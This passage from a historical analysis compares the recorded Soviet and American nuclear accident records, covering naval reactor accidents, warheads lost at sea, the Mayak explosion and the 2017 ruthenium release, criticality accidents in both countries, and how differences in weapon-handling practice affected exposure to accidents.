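| All accepted events | 35 (one per 220 reactor-years) | 6 (one per 680) |
| Severe accidents | about 20 (one per 385) | 3 (one per 1,370) |
| Accidents to the reactor itself | 16 (one per 480) | 0 |

Ølgaard concludes that the Western safety record was better by a factor of three to four. Measured per vessel instead of per reactor, the gap in severe accidents could be as large as a factor of seven. But the gap is widest for accidents that a navy could hide, and it disappears for sinkings, which could not be hidden. Ølgaard acknowledged that the US Navy "may simply have been better" at avoiding publicity. The American record may therefore be the less complete one, which is the reverse of the usual worry. By 1996, Russian submariners had published memoirs and environmental groups had studied the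 Northern Fleet, while American submarine operations were still very secret.

Physical evidence makes it more likely that the American and Soviet navies really differed in safety. Ølgaard compared the Soviet accident reports with the damaged reactors that the Soviet navy had dumped at sea or left in laid-up submarines, and found that they matched well. Five submarines with damaged cores were still awaiting disposal. An American accident on that scale would have led to a long repair or an early retirement, which is hard to conceal in a navy whose ships are publicly listed. If Western navies had damaged reactors as often as the Soviet navy did, they would have had about eight or nine such accidents in 4,100 reactor-years. It is hard to believe that they hid all of these, though they could have hidden some.

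Ølgaard traced much of the Soviet record to design and training. Fires and explosions caused 11 of the 35 accepted events, including the sinkings of all three nuclear-powered submarines that the navy never recovered. He thought the submarines had poor fire protection, the crews had too little firefighting training, or both. Early Soviet reactors also had limited emergency cooling. In the American losses, he thought a seawater leak probably sank *Thresher* and a defective weapon probably sank *Scorpion*, though the cause of *Scorpion*'s loss is still disputed.

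How the navy crewed its patrols added to the risk. K-219's last patrol began on 4 September 1986 under Igor Britanov, who usually commanded a different submarine. An account published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association, describes the crew as borrowed from K-241 and filled out with other specialists. Training for a patrol had "never been so chaotic". The submarine had already had an accident in August 1973. These facts don't prove what caused the explosion, but they all concern how much care a navy takes, which an accident total does not measure.

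### Warheads on the sea floor

Estimates made without access to archives can be too high as well as too low. In June 1989 Greenpeace and the Institute for Policy Studies published a study of naval accidents by William Arkin and Joshua Handler. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the study counted nine nuclear reactors on the ocean floor, six of them Soviet, and at least 50 nuclear warheads, 43 of them Soviet. Podvig (2025) gives a much lower Soviet total of 25 weapons on three submarines.

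Neither total is broken down by submarine, but the IAEA's entries suggest how both could have arisen. K-129 carried three missiles and two nuclear torpedoes. If the Americans recovered the torpedoes, three weapons stayed on the sea floor. *Komsomolets* carried two weapons. The IAEA also has an unconfirmed report of a submarine lost in the north-east Atlantic in April 1970 with four weapons, which is almost certainly K-8. Together these make nine, so a total of 43 leaves 34 for K-219. Submarines of its class had 16 missiles, and two warheads per missile plus two nuclear torpedoes would make 34.

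Podvig may have reached 25 by counting K-129, K-219 and *Komsomolets* as his three submarines and leaving out K-8. Subtracting all five weapons on K-129 and the two on *Komsomolets* leaves 18 for K-219, which is one warhead per missile and two torpedoes.

| Submarine | A breakdown that gives 43 | A breakdown that gives 25 |
|---|---|---|
| K-129 | 3 | 5 |
| K-8 | 4 | not counted |
| K-219 | 34 | 18 |
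| *Komsomolets* | 2 | 2 |

This is a reconstruction, and other combinations would give the same sums. If it is right, most of the gap comes from one assumption about K-219's missiles, and both totals need correcting. With one warhead per missile and K-8 included, 27 Soviet weapons would be on the sea floor, far fewer than the 1989 study presented as a minimum.

The study's count of six reactors also seems too high. K-8 and K-219 had two each and *Komsomolets* had one, which makes five. In the spring of 1989 outsiders knew little about *Komsomolets*, a new and unique submarine, and may have assumed that it had two reactors like most of the others.

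Arkin and Handler corrected the American record from ships' logs, but they had no Soviet logs. Researchers can now also use official figures on how many American nuclear weapons were at sea up to 1991, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassified* describes. The Russian navy has released nothing similar, so an outsider has to assume that a lost submarine carried a standard load of weapons.

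Rumours can also add whole accidents to the record. The IAEA's Soviet list contains five unconfirmed events, including the loss of nuclear torpedoes in the Bay of Naples in January 1970 and of a destroyer carrying nuclear weapons in the Black Sea in September 1974. A third is the loss of a submarine off Kamchatka in June 1983 with eight nuclear weapons, which were reportedly never recovered. The date and place match the sinking of K-429, which the navy did recover. Adding the unconfirmed events to the confirmed ones would probably count K-8 twice and treat K-429's weapons as still on the sea floor.

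The American list has similar faults, some of which could have been found by comparing it with a document the US had already released. The IAEA marks five losses of aircraft or bombs as unconfirmed, saying that the US government had neither confirmed nor denied that nuclear material was present. But the Defense Department's 1981 list had already described at least two of them, the bomb dropped from a B-50 in November 1950 and the B-47 that vanished in March 1956. The IAEA also places the B-47's loss in the Red Sea instead of the Mediterranean.

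### The explosion at Mayak

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium works near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste heated up and dried out until the salts in it exploded. The explosion was chemical rather than nuclear. Most of the radioactive material fell close to the tank, but about a tenth rose into a plume that contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. A local newspaper said the resulting glow in the sky was the northern lights. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people away.

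The explosion did not involve a weapon, so it does not belong in a count of weapon accidents, but it is useful evidence of how long a very large accident could stay out of the public record. The wind blew the plume north-east, into the Soviet interior, and no foreign monitoring station raised an alarm.

American intelligence heard about the accident from people instead. The Black Vault's *Declassified NRC Document Sheds Light on Kyshtym Nuclear Explosion* describes a 1978 paper in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, collected several CIA reports. In one report, from May 1958, Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world fair independently described an accidental "atomic explosion" in the Chelyabinsk region. They thought the explosion was common knowledge throughout the Soviet Union and had killed several scores of people. Another informant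 said shops in a nearby town had stopped selling milk, meat and other food until new supplies arrived under strict controls.

The CIA had the right region within eight months, but its informants were wrong about the type of explosion and dated it to the spring of 1958. One of the much less reliable reports described a Soviet film in which a 20-megaton bomb destroyed a city built for the purpose in the Urals, leaving only its underground railway. Seismographs around the world would have recorded an explosion of that size, and there is no other sign of it. An analyst reading these reports in 1958 could reasonably have believed that something terrible had happened without being able to identify the event.

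The public first heard of the disaster in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned it in the British magazine *New Scientist*. He had assumed that Western experts already knew. Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. The next month another émigré, the scientist Lev Tumerman, wrote that he had driven through the area in 1960. He said that the villages were gone and that road signs warned drivers to keep their windows closed and not to stop.

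Medvedev then looked for evidence in published Soviet science. He found many papers on how strontium and caesium moved through lakes, plants and animals, with the place names left out. The studies covered areas far too large for a deliberate experiment. He used the animal species and sample dates to work out roughly where and when the contamination had happened. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reached much the same conclusion from similar papers and from maps from which villages had disappeared. But in 1979 four authors, including Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director, questioned in the journal *Science* whether the area was contaminated as Medvedev had described.

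The CIA released censored reports on the explosion in 1977, after an anti-nuclear group founded by the campaigner Ralph Nader requested them under FOIA. American officials also asked their Soviet counterparts about it during visits. According to The Black Vault, one Soviet official, L. M. Voronin, replied that he knew nothing about an accident and that his agency dealt only with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Soviet officials finally acknowledged the explosion in 1989 and gave technical details to an international meeting in Vienna that November.

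| Who knew | When | Years after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, from informants | 1958 | less than 1 |
| The Western public, from Medvedev | 1976 | 19 |
| The public, from CIA papers | 1977 | 20 |
| The public, from Soviet officials | 1989 | 32 |

Soviet secrecy only partly explains the lack of public information during the first 19 years. The public record depended on two governments, and for most of that time neither disclosed what it knew.

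### Why Washington stayed quiet

The Cold War rivalry gave the US government a good reason to publicise a Soviet disaster, so its silence needs an explanation. The passages that The Black Vault quotes from the released papers record what informants said, but not why officials kept the reports secret. Explanations therefore depend on circumstantial evidence.

Medvedev and Nader's group suspected that officials wanted to protect the American nuclear industry. The timing fits this suspicion, since the first large American nuclear power station started up in December 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. It also stored liquid waste in tanks at its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, so if news of an exploding waste tank had come out, people would have asked awkward questions about Hanford. But a fire at the British reactor at Windscale had become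 public in October 1957 without stopping the American programme. The motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that anyone acted on it.

The CIA also had sources to protect. Its informants had talked to Soviet citizens who could have been identified and punished, and its U-2 planes were secretly photographing the Urals until a Soviet missile shot one down there in May 1960. The deletions in the reports released in 1977 fit this explanation, although censors also delete material out of habit. The agency's silence about K-129 shows it was willing to keep a Soviet accident secret to protect an operation.

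Finally, officials may not have been sure enough of the facts. The documents support this explanation best, because the reports got both the date and the kind of explosion wrong. A mistaken public accusation would have been embarrassing. Uncertainty is a weaker excuse after November 1976, when Medvedev's account gave the agency good reason to look at its old reports again, but it still released them only when someone asked.

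Doubt about the facts and the need to protect sources are probably enough to explain the silence of the late 1950s. Concern for the nuclear industry may have made it easier to keep quiet later, when those reasons had weakened. Researchers cannot assume that a rival government would have announced any Soviet accident it discovered.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

Sixty years after the Mayak explosion, Europe had far more monitoring stations, and their operators could publish results without relying on an intelligence agency. In late September and early October 2017, stations from Scandinavia to Greece detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The concentrations were too low to endanger anyone in Europe. By November, the French radiation safety institute had used weather data to trace the cloud to a region between the Volga and the Urals.

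The Russian state nuclear company Rosatom denied that there had been an accident at any of its plants. But the Russian weather service published measurements from Argayash, a village near Mayak, where ruthenium levels had been almost a thousand times higher than in the previous month. A Russian commission suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA knew of no satellite that matched this explanation.

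In 2019 a large group of European scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. The cloud contained ruthenium but almost none of the other substances that a damaged reactor releases, which suggested that it came from a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. The group estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels, well under 1 percent of what escaped in 1957. Russia has not acknowledged an accident at Mayak, so outsiders know roughly when and where the release happened but not what went wrong.

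Such monitoring would have been much less useful for detecting a damaged nuclear weapon. A burning or exploding warhead scatters plutonium, most of which settles nearby. According to the IAEA, the two bombs that broke open at Palomares contaminated 2.26 square kilometres, and most of the plutonium from the four destroyed at Thule stayed within 50 kilometres of the crash. A similar accident at a base deep inside the Soviet Union could have required a large clean-up without any foreign station detecting it.

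## Criticality accidents before and after Russia shared its records

Russia opened its files on criticality accidents, which are unintended nuclear chain reactions that give off intense radiation but do not explode like a bomb. In the 1990s, Russian and American specialists worked together on a list of these accidents. An American list already existed, so the public record can be compared before and after the Russians contributed. All but two of the accidents the Russians added had happened before the American list came out. The comparison is therefore the nearest thing to a natural experiment on unequal access, because only the information about those past accidents changed.

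### Chain reactions in plants and laboratories

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small amount of material, most of the neutrons escape. The material becomes critical when enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction going, and beyond that point the reaction grows.

Whether material becomes critical depends on its amount, shape and surroundings. A solution that is safe in a narrow pipe can become critical in a wide drum, because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Anything that reflects neutrons back, including a human body, also helps the reaction. In January 1958 three workers at the Mayak plutonium works picked up a tank of uranium solution to pour it out. As they moved it, the solution changed shape and their bodies reflected neutrons into it. It became critical, and all three died within a week.

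A typical accident of this kind involves about 10¹⁷ fissions, which release roughly as much energy as 650 grams of high explosive, mostly as heat. Bubbles and expansion usually stop the reaction, but it can start again as the liquid settles or cools. The radiation can kill someone standing beside a vessel without damaging the vessel.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) separates accidents in processing plants from those in reactors and laboratory experiments. Plant workers dissolve, purify and shape nuclear material, and their rules and equipment are supposed to keep it from coming close to criticality. They are usually not experts in the physics, and they may work within arm's length of the material. Experimenters approach criticality on purpose, normally from behind shielding or by remote control. For them, an accident is a reaction that starts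 unexpectedly or grows larger than they intended.

### The 1989 and 2000 editions

William Stratton of the Los Alamos laboratory published the first version of *A Review of Criticality Accidents* in 1967, and his colleague David Smith revised it. The revised edition (Stratton and Smith, 1989) covers 41 accidents. The 2000 edition, by three American and three Russian authors, covers 60.

| Accidents | 1989 edition | 2000 edition |
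|---|---|---|
| Processing plants: United States | 7 | 7 |
| Processing plants: Soviet Union and Russia | 0 | 13 |
| Processing plants: Britain | 1 | 1 |
| Processing plants: Japan | 0 | 1 |
| Reactors and experiments: United States | 26 | 26 |
| Reactors and experiments: Soviet Union and Russia | 1 | 6 |
| Reactors and experiments: other countries | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 60 |

The 1989 edition already included all 33 of the American accidents known in 2000. Two of the 19 Russian accidents happened in 1997, after that edition was published. It included none of the other 17, which happened in the Soviet period, 12 of them in plants. Assuming that the 2000 list is complete, the recording probability for someone relying on this review in 1989 was therefore zero for Soviet accidents and 100 percent for American ones.

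Nine people had died within weeks of the missing accidents, as many as in all 41 accidents in the 1989 edition combined.

In 1989 the count of plant accidents was seven American and no Soviet ones. The corrected count for the same period is seven American and 12 Soviet, as one would expect if unequal access was the main cause of the original gap. The corrected count is weak evidence that Soviet plants were more dangerous. If each of the 19 accidents had been equally likely to happen in either country, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 36 percent of the time. The count is also not adjusted for how much material each country processed. McLaughlin and colleagues found that both countries had about one plant accident a year around 1960, and that the frequency fell roughly tenfold after the mid-1960s.

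The 1989 edition had one Soviet entry under reactors and experiments, headed "The U.S.S.R, 1953 or 1954". It reported that two people close to a reactor had received radiation doses of 300 and 450 roentgens, but gave no place, cause or exact date. Stratton and Smith suspected an accident with a small experimental assembly, possibly of metal, and estimated how many fissions it had produced. The 2000 edition deleted the entry. It concluded, from the original reference and discussions with Russian experts, that something other than a reactor accident had exposed the two people.

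An accident much like the one Stratton and Smith imagined did happen at the Sarov weapons laboratory in April 1953. An operator working alone fitted stops of the wrong thickness between two parts of a plutonium assembly, and part of the plutonium melted. But the two people who later inspected the damage received less than 2 rad each, so this cannot be the event in the old entry. The 1989 edition therefore omitted all 17 Soviet accidents and listed one that had not happened.

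The omissions also affected safety advice. Schlesser (1992), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a Los Alamos training manual, reprints an April 1992 article by Thomas McLaughlin, later first author on the 2000 edition. McLaughlin wrote that specialists knew of only eight plant accidents, all with material in solution, and argued that reasonable controls could make an accident with metal or dry material "so unlikely as to be considered incredible". But an accident with metal had happened in December 1978 at the Siberian Chemical Combine, a plant near Tomsk. Two operators lost track of which plutonium ingots they had moved, and one of them put a fourth ingot into a container meant for one. He lost both arms up to the elbow. McLaughlin's advice may still have been sound, since the operators had broken the rules, but he gave it without knowing about the most relevant case.

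### How Los Alamos obtained the Russian accounts

American and Russian laboratories began to cooperate in the early 1990s. By 1994 Los Alamos was in contact about criticality safety with four Russian institutes: the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, the weapons laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk, and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow.

The Obninsk institute was the most important for the plant accidents because its staff oversaw criticality safety at all four sites where the accidents had happened. Mayak had seven accidents, the Siberian Chemical Combine had four, and fuel plants at Electrostal and Novosibirsk had one each. The three Russian authors worked at Obninsk, and safety staff from the four sites took part.

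The accounts came from original Russian notes and from people with firsthand knowledge of the accidents. The American authors checked the details by telephone, often when it was late at night in Russia. They also questioned visitors to Los Alamos after the day's other business. Four specialists from Sarov and Snezhinsk once answered questions for about three hours at an American author's home. Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak spent a similar evening there and came back two days later for another four hours. The US Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped pay for the project, which took nearly eight years.

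An earlier Russian account shows why so much checking was necessary. The 1997 revision of Schlesser's manual includes a 1995 conference paper in which the same three Obninsk authors described 12 plant accidents. By 2000 they had changed three of the dates, including that of an accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine, which they moved from August to July 1961. They had also reduced the stated volume of a tank involved in a 1968 accident at Mayak from 4,000 litres to 1,000. If specialists who could consult the plants made such mistakes, a single newspaper article about a missile explosion needs even more caution.

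Specialists could also check accident reports by using the mass, volume and shape of the material to estimate whether it could have become critical. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) applied hand calculations to 21 Russian, American and British plant accidents and found the reported conditions credible. In the 2000 edition, McLaughlin and colleagues were satisfied with 18 of the 21 accidents they could test. In the other three, all Soviet, the reported amount of material seemed too small. Reflection from nearby objects could explain two of these, and uncertainty about the amount could explain the third. Such calculations can expose invented or badly remembered figures, but they cannot reveal unreported accidents.

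### Mayak, March 1953

The earliest plant accident on the list happened at Mayak more than four years before the waste explosion there. Workers kept purified plutonium solution in 15 identical steel vessels, each 40 centimetres across, until the next stage of processing. The rules allowed 500 grams of plutonium per vessel and required three vessels to stay empty to reduce the number of neutrons passing between the others.

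On Sunday 15 March 1953, two of these three vessels were in use, and the log showed three vessels over the limit. New solution was due, so two operators used a vacuum hose to move the contents of the two vessels into vessel 18, which the log showed as empty. According to the plan, vessel 18 would then hold 26 litres of solution with 624 grams of plutonium, which was itself above the limit.

Someone had already put five litres from another vessel into vessel 18 without recording it, so the operators ended up with about 31 litres containing 850 grams. Investigators later worked out that 30 litres containing 825 grams was enough for a chain reaction.

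The operator standing next to the vessel disconnected the hose, saw the solution foam and felt that the vessel was hot. The building had no criticality alarm, and neither operator had any training in criticality. They pumped the solution back, diluted it and divided it between two other vessels. They decided not to report what they had seen, and carried on with the shift.

Two days later the operator who had stood by the vessel became ill and asked for medical help, which led to an investigation. He had received about 1,000 rad, and a few hundred rad to the whole body can be fatal. He lost both legs but lived for another 35 years. His colleague, who was further away, received about 100 rad. The investigators never found out who had moved the missing five litres, or when.

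If both operators had received the smaller dose, the managers at Mayak might never have learned of the accident. The count of 13 Russian plant accidents is therefore best treated as a minimum, even though the 2000 edition was believed to include them all. A small chain reaction in an American plant without an alarm could also have gone unnoticed.

### Wood River Junction, July 1964

The American accident that most resembles this one happened at a private plant in Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, which recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap. The plant had opened in March 1964. It used a solvent, trichloroethane, that picked up small amounts of uranium. Workers recovered this uranium by shaking the solvent with sodium carbonate in narrow 11-litre bottles.

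Shaking the bottles was slow. On 16 July a supervisor allowed an operator to use a tank 46 centimetres wide instead, provided the solvent contained very little uranium. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method.

On 23 July workers found uranium crystals blocking a pipe and dissolved them with steam. They drained the extremely concentrated solution into bottles identical to those used for the solvent and labelled them correctly. The next evening an operator asked whether he should wash some solvent. His supervisor said it was unnecessary, but he went to do it anyway and picked up a bottle of the concentrated solution by mistake. He carried it to the third floor and poured it into the tank. Investigators later found the label on the floor near his cart.

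The operator saw a flash, and about a fifth of the liquid splashed out of the tank. He fell, got up and ran to an emergency building 180 metres away. He had received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent and the shift supervisor went in to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer, and as the liquid settled into a more compact shape, it became critical again. Neither man noticed, because the alarm was still sounding from the first reaction. Specialists deduced the second reaction only because the men's doses, about 60 and 100 rad, were too high for what they said they had done.

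Some causes were the same at both plants. People used vessels of a dangerous shape, relied on rules to prevent accidents, and then broke or bypassed them. McLaughlin and colleagues found that human error was the dominant cause of all 22 plant accidents. They also held managers and regulators partly responsible, and noted that no regulator had visited Wood River Junction in the 131 days since it opened.

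The two countries differed much more in how quickly others could learn from such accidents. Uranium solution became critical in a drum at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee in June 1958, and the trade journal *Nucleonics* published an account that November. The Russian specialists presented their account of the 1953 Mayak accident at an international conference in 1995, 42 years later.

### Why most of the experiment accidents are American

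Access to Russian records made less difference to the list of reactor and experiment accidents. The 2000 edition has 26 American accidents in this category and six Russian ones. The remaining six happened in Canada (two), Yugoslavia, France, Belgium and Argentina.

One likely reason is that Americans did more experiments. A slide in Schlesser's manual lists about 50,000 experiments and 30 accidents outside Russia, or one accident for every 1,700 experiments. At that rate, six accidents would correspond to about 10,000 Russian experiments. The Obninsk authors gave no national total, but they wrote that their laboratory had done thousands, and other institutes did more, so 10,000 is believable.

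American compilers also used a broad definition of an accident. In 1954, engineers in Idaho deliberately pushed an old test reactor called BORAX-I hard enough to melt about 4 percent of its fuel plates, and it blew apart. Stratton and Smith included the event, although they called it an accident only because it was larger than expected. Twelve of the 26 American accidents happened at Los Alamos, where Stratton worked. Hugh Paxton, a veteran of the laboratory, recalls in the foreword to the 2000 edition that staff circulated accounts of even harmless accidents to discourage repeats.

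Russian reporting of accidents during experiments was probably less complete than American reporting. Three of the six Russian accidents on record killed someone, compared with three of the 26 American ones. Leaving out harmless accidents raises the proportion that are fatal, so some harmless Russian accidents may be missing. The proportions are much closer for processing plants, where two of seven American accidents and three of 13 Russian ones were fatal.

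The Kurchatov Institute's record supports the same conclusion. *Summary of Two Criticality Accidents at the Russian Research Center "Kurchatov Institute"* (Parfanovich, 1998) says the institute built numerous facilities for such experiments from the early 1950s, and reports two criticality accidents, 100 days apart in 1971. In the first, two men received about 1,500 rem to their feet. In the second, operators drained a tank too quickly, its base plate sagged, and the fuel rods fell into an arrangement that became critical, killing two people. The institute probably also had accidents that hurt nobody.

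The high share of deaths could also reflect a real difference in safety. After a hand-operated experiment killed the physicist Louis Slotin at Los Alamos in 1946, American laboratories moved these experiments behind shielding or to a safe distance. Only one of the 22 American accidents after that was fatal. At Snezhinsk in April 1968, two specialists were lowering a heavy uranium shell onto a uranium core, a step the equipment could not do by remote control. One worked the hoist while the other guided the shell by hand. The assembly became critical, and both men died.

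The Russian plant figures are more reliable than the experiment figures because the Obninsk institute oversaw the plants and had a professional reason to know about every accident. The experiment figures depended on what each laboratory reported. The ratio of 26 to 6 probably reflects both more American experiments and fuller American reporting, but without a Russian total for experiments there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

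### What carries over to weapon accidents

The history of criticality accidents makes it harder to treat the lack of known Soviet weapon accidents as evidence of safety. Soviet engineers investigated their plant accidents, and in 1958 the head of the nuclear programme, Igor Kurchatov, started a laboratory to prevent more of them. Some of the original notes survived into the 1990s. The main obstacle to learning about the accidents was that the records had not been released. The defence ministry may have similar files on damaged warheads.

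But the change in the number of known plant accidents cannot be used to estimate the number of hidden weapon accidents. Plants in both countries processed the same materials with similar chemistry, so similar numbers of accidents are unsurprising. The two armed forces, however, handled their weapons differently, most obviously in whether their bombers carried them in flight.

Plant accidents were also unusually easy to hide. They happened inside closed sites and did not damage equipment, and only one of the 22 spread measurable contamination beyond the plant. The comparison is therefore most informative about small handling accidents with weapons, such as dropping a warhead in a storage depot. Podvig also has the most trouble documenting these accidents.

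Different organisations held the records, too. The Russian contributors whom McLaughlin and colleagues thank came from nuclear plants and research institutes, not from the 12th Main Directorate, the navy or the Strategic Rocket Forces. Describing a chain reaction in a tank of solution reveals little about a weapon, but a useful report on a damaged warhead might have to explain how its safety devices work. Even so, when foreign colleagues asked about safety in the 1990s, the weapons laboratory at Sarov was willing to discuss some sensitive work. Its specialists described a 1963 accident with a plutonium core surrounded by lithium deuteride, a fuel for hydrogen bombs.

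The two countries have never reviewed their weapon accidents together in this way. Such a review would also be harder to check, because calculation cannot confirm that a missile caught fire while hanging from a crane, whereas a physicist can calculate whether 31 litres of plutonium solution would become critical.

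## How often each side exposed its weapons to accidents

The main alternative to the archival explanation is that the United States had more accidents because it flew and moved its weapons more, which exposed them to risks they don't face in storage, such as falling out of an aircraft. If so, the American list would be much longer than the Soviet one even if Moscow had opened every file.

The dates on the American list give some support to the idea that greater exposure led to more accidents. Thirty of the 32 accidents happened in the 18 years up to the Thule crash of January 1968, or about 1.7 a year. The United States then ended airborne alert, and the Department of Defense lists only two accidents for the next 13 years. Unequal access cannot explain this fall, because the same researchers compiled the whole list in one winter. Reduced exposure is probably not the only reason, since engineers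 were also making the weapons safer.

### American flights, alerts and overseas bases

In the 1950s, American crews routinely flew nuclear weapons from base to base. In July 1957, a C-124 transport left Delaware with three bombs and one capsule of nuclear material. Two engines lost power, and the crew dropped two of the bombs into the Atlantic to stay in the air, then landed near Atlantic City with the third. A search for the dropped bombs found nothing.

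Bombers also carried weapons on overseas deployments and practice missions. Some rules meant to prevent one kind of accident on these flights made another kind more likely. During take-off and landing, crews removed the pin that locked a bomb in place so that they could drop it quickly in an emergency. The bomb that fell near Kirtland in May 1957 came loose while someone was removing this pin.

Airborne alert was a response to Soviet missiles. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, expected that a surprise attack could soon destroy his aircraft on the ground, while bombers already in the air would survive. Burr (2010) describes the first test, which ran from September to December 1958 at Loring Air Force Base in Maine and was also the first exercise with high-yield sealed-pit weapons. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep the test at Loring so that a crash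 on take-off or landing could scatter radioactive material at only one base. He had reason to worry, because one B-52 had caught fire at Loring in June and another crashed near the base in early September. President Eisenhower did not let the aircraft carry nuclear weapons until mid-October.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), American crews had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert missions by early 1961. During Chrome Dome, the main phase of the programme, up to 12 armed bombers were in the air at a time, each on a 24-hour mission. During the Cuban missile crisis there were as many as 75 flights a day. By January 1966 the number had dropped to four aircraft.

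These figures give a rough accident rate. If between four and 12 bombers took off each day from early 1961 to January 1966, and four a day for the next two years, there were about 16,000 to 31,000 flights, including the earlier missions. The magazine counts five B-52 crashes on airborne alert, or one for every 3,000 to 6,000 flights. The Department of Defense says one of the five bombers, which crashed in Maryland in 1964, was flying home with its bombs in a "ferry configuration". Excluding that crash gives one for every 4,000 to 8,000 flights. A crash on any single flight was therefore unlikely, but several were likely over this many flights.

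The accidents often had trivial causes. The fire that brought down the bomber at Thule started because the crew had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. In March 1961 a B-52 over California lost cabin pressure and had to descend. It burned more fuel than planned at the lower altitude and ran out before it could reach a tanker.

Other aircraft stood loaded on the ground, ready to take off at short notice, and crews practised for this with live weapons on board. In January 1958, at an overseas base, a B-47 was making a simulated take-off at about 30 knots when a wheel casting failed. The tail hit the runway, a fuel tank ruptured and the aircraft burned for seven hours. Commanders temporarily suspended such exercises and had B-47 wheels checked for defects. Ground alert continued long after 1968.

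Overseas bases added flights and handling of weapons. In March 1958 George Vest, a political adviser at the US European Command, warned in a letter later published by the National Security Archive that accidents would "naturally increase" as more American nuclear weapons arrived in Western Europe. He thought most would happen away from American bases, for example when an aircraft overshot the runway at Rhein-Main in West Germany.

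### Soviet storage, rail transport and submarine patrols

In Podvig's reconstruction, Soviet practice was very different. In the first decade, the weapons industry rather than the armed forces stored, assembled and delivered the weapons. It kept them as components in dedicated stores, and political and military leaders apparently had to decide jointly to release them. The 12th Main Directorate took over in 1958, but at first the weapons stayed where they were. To prepare an attack, its troops would have had to take warheads out of storage, move them to an agreed point and fit them to missiles or load them onto aircraft.

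Early Soviet missiles were on duty without warheads, so a fuel explosion could not damage a nuclear weapon, even if it killed the missile's crew.

Safety was not the main reason for this arrangement. The first weapons needed specialists to assemble them, and early intercontinental missiles could not stay ready for long anyway. Soviet planners also expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to bring the weapons out.

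In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet missiles in silos began to carry warheads permanently. The two UR-100 explosions happened in 1967, early in that change. Two events are too few to establish a trend, but they are what one would expect if greater exposure led to more accidents.

The Soviet navy was always an exception, because its submarines carried nuclear weapons on continuous patrols. Podvig calls accidents involving nuclear weapons on submarines "rather frequent". Most known Soviet weapon accidents were naval, while most American ones involved aircraft. In both countries, most known accidents happened where the armed forces most often carried weapons ready for use. This fits the exposure explanation, although accidents at sea are among the hardest to hide.

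The Soviet Union moved weapons between stores by rail and later also drove missiles around on heavy launcher trucks. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project mentions accounts of these trucks rolling over, but no reported serious accident. A rollover with a warhead on board would be at least an incident under American definitions, and might be an accident, depending on what happened to the warhead.

Central storage reduces the occasions for an accident, but it puts many weapons in one place, where the explosion of one could set off others. American scientists called this problem POPCORN, according to the National Security Archive's (2022) description of the Stevens history. Los Alamos studied it in 1960 and again in 1975, when a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission conceded that "there may be a problem". Nobody outside Russia knows whether Soviet warheads had the same weakness.

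### Did Soviet aircraft ever stand or fly armed?

The exposure explanation depends heavily on Podvig's claim that Soviet bombers never carried nuclear weapons except for tests. He has to base this claim on the same closed record that makes Soviet accidents hard to count, and he words it carefully. He says that there are "no indications" of armed patrols, and he adds on his website that he has seen nothing to suggest otherwise. A few armed practice flights in the 1960s could easily have left no trace in the memoirs and histories he uses.

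A regular Soviet programme would have been much harder to hide. American airborne alert involved thousands of flights, fleets of tankers and agreements with other governments, and Power announced it publicly. Foreign radar operators could have noticed Soviet bombers on similar patrols, though not whether they carried weapons. The aborted test of 1955 also suggests that landing with a live bomb was not routine. According to Podvig's website, it nearly gave everyone involved a heart attack. However, this is weak evidence about later decades.

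The claim is weaker for aircraft on the ground. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union did not practise ground alert in the early years and kept its shorter-range weapons apart from their aircraft and launchers. But Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who headed US Air Force intelligence in Europe, wrote in a memo that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on 24-hour alert in November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer. One squadron in each regiment was armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes, according to the memo, which Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes.

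The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO exercise led to the Soviets arming 100 jets* estimates that about 96 aircraft in eight regiments were involved, if the intelligence was accurate. It adds that each regiment normally had one squadron that specialised in nuclear strikes and regularly practised loading and unloading weapons. The article does not make clear how often these weapons were live. The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) summarises British and American reports from the same weeks, which also mention nuclear weapons being moved to the units that would deliver them.

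These reports are consistent with Podvig's account, in which aircraft would be loaded in a crisis, but they do show some Soviet exposure on the ground. They also show that American intelligence could notice when Soviet aircraft in East Germany were armed, so decades of routine ground alert there would probably have left some trace in American files. The same inference cannot be made for bases deep inside the Soviet Union.

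### Sorting the 32 accidents

If different operating practices explain the gap, removing the American accidents that happened in situations Soviet forces avoided should eliminate most of it. The table groups all 32 American accidents by setting and compares them with the known Soviet accidents from the same period, 1950 to 1980. The Soviet cases are the two silo explosions, the losses of K-129 and K-8, and the missile explosion at Vilyuchinsk.

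| Setting | American accidents | Soviet practice | Known Soviet accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers and patrol aircraft in flight | 18 | Apparently only for nuclear tests | 0 |
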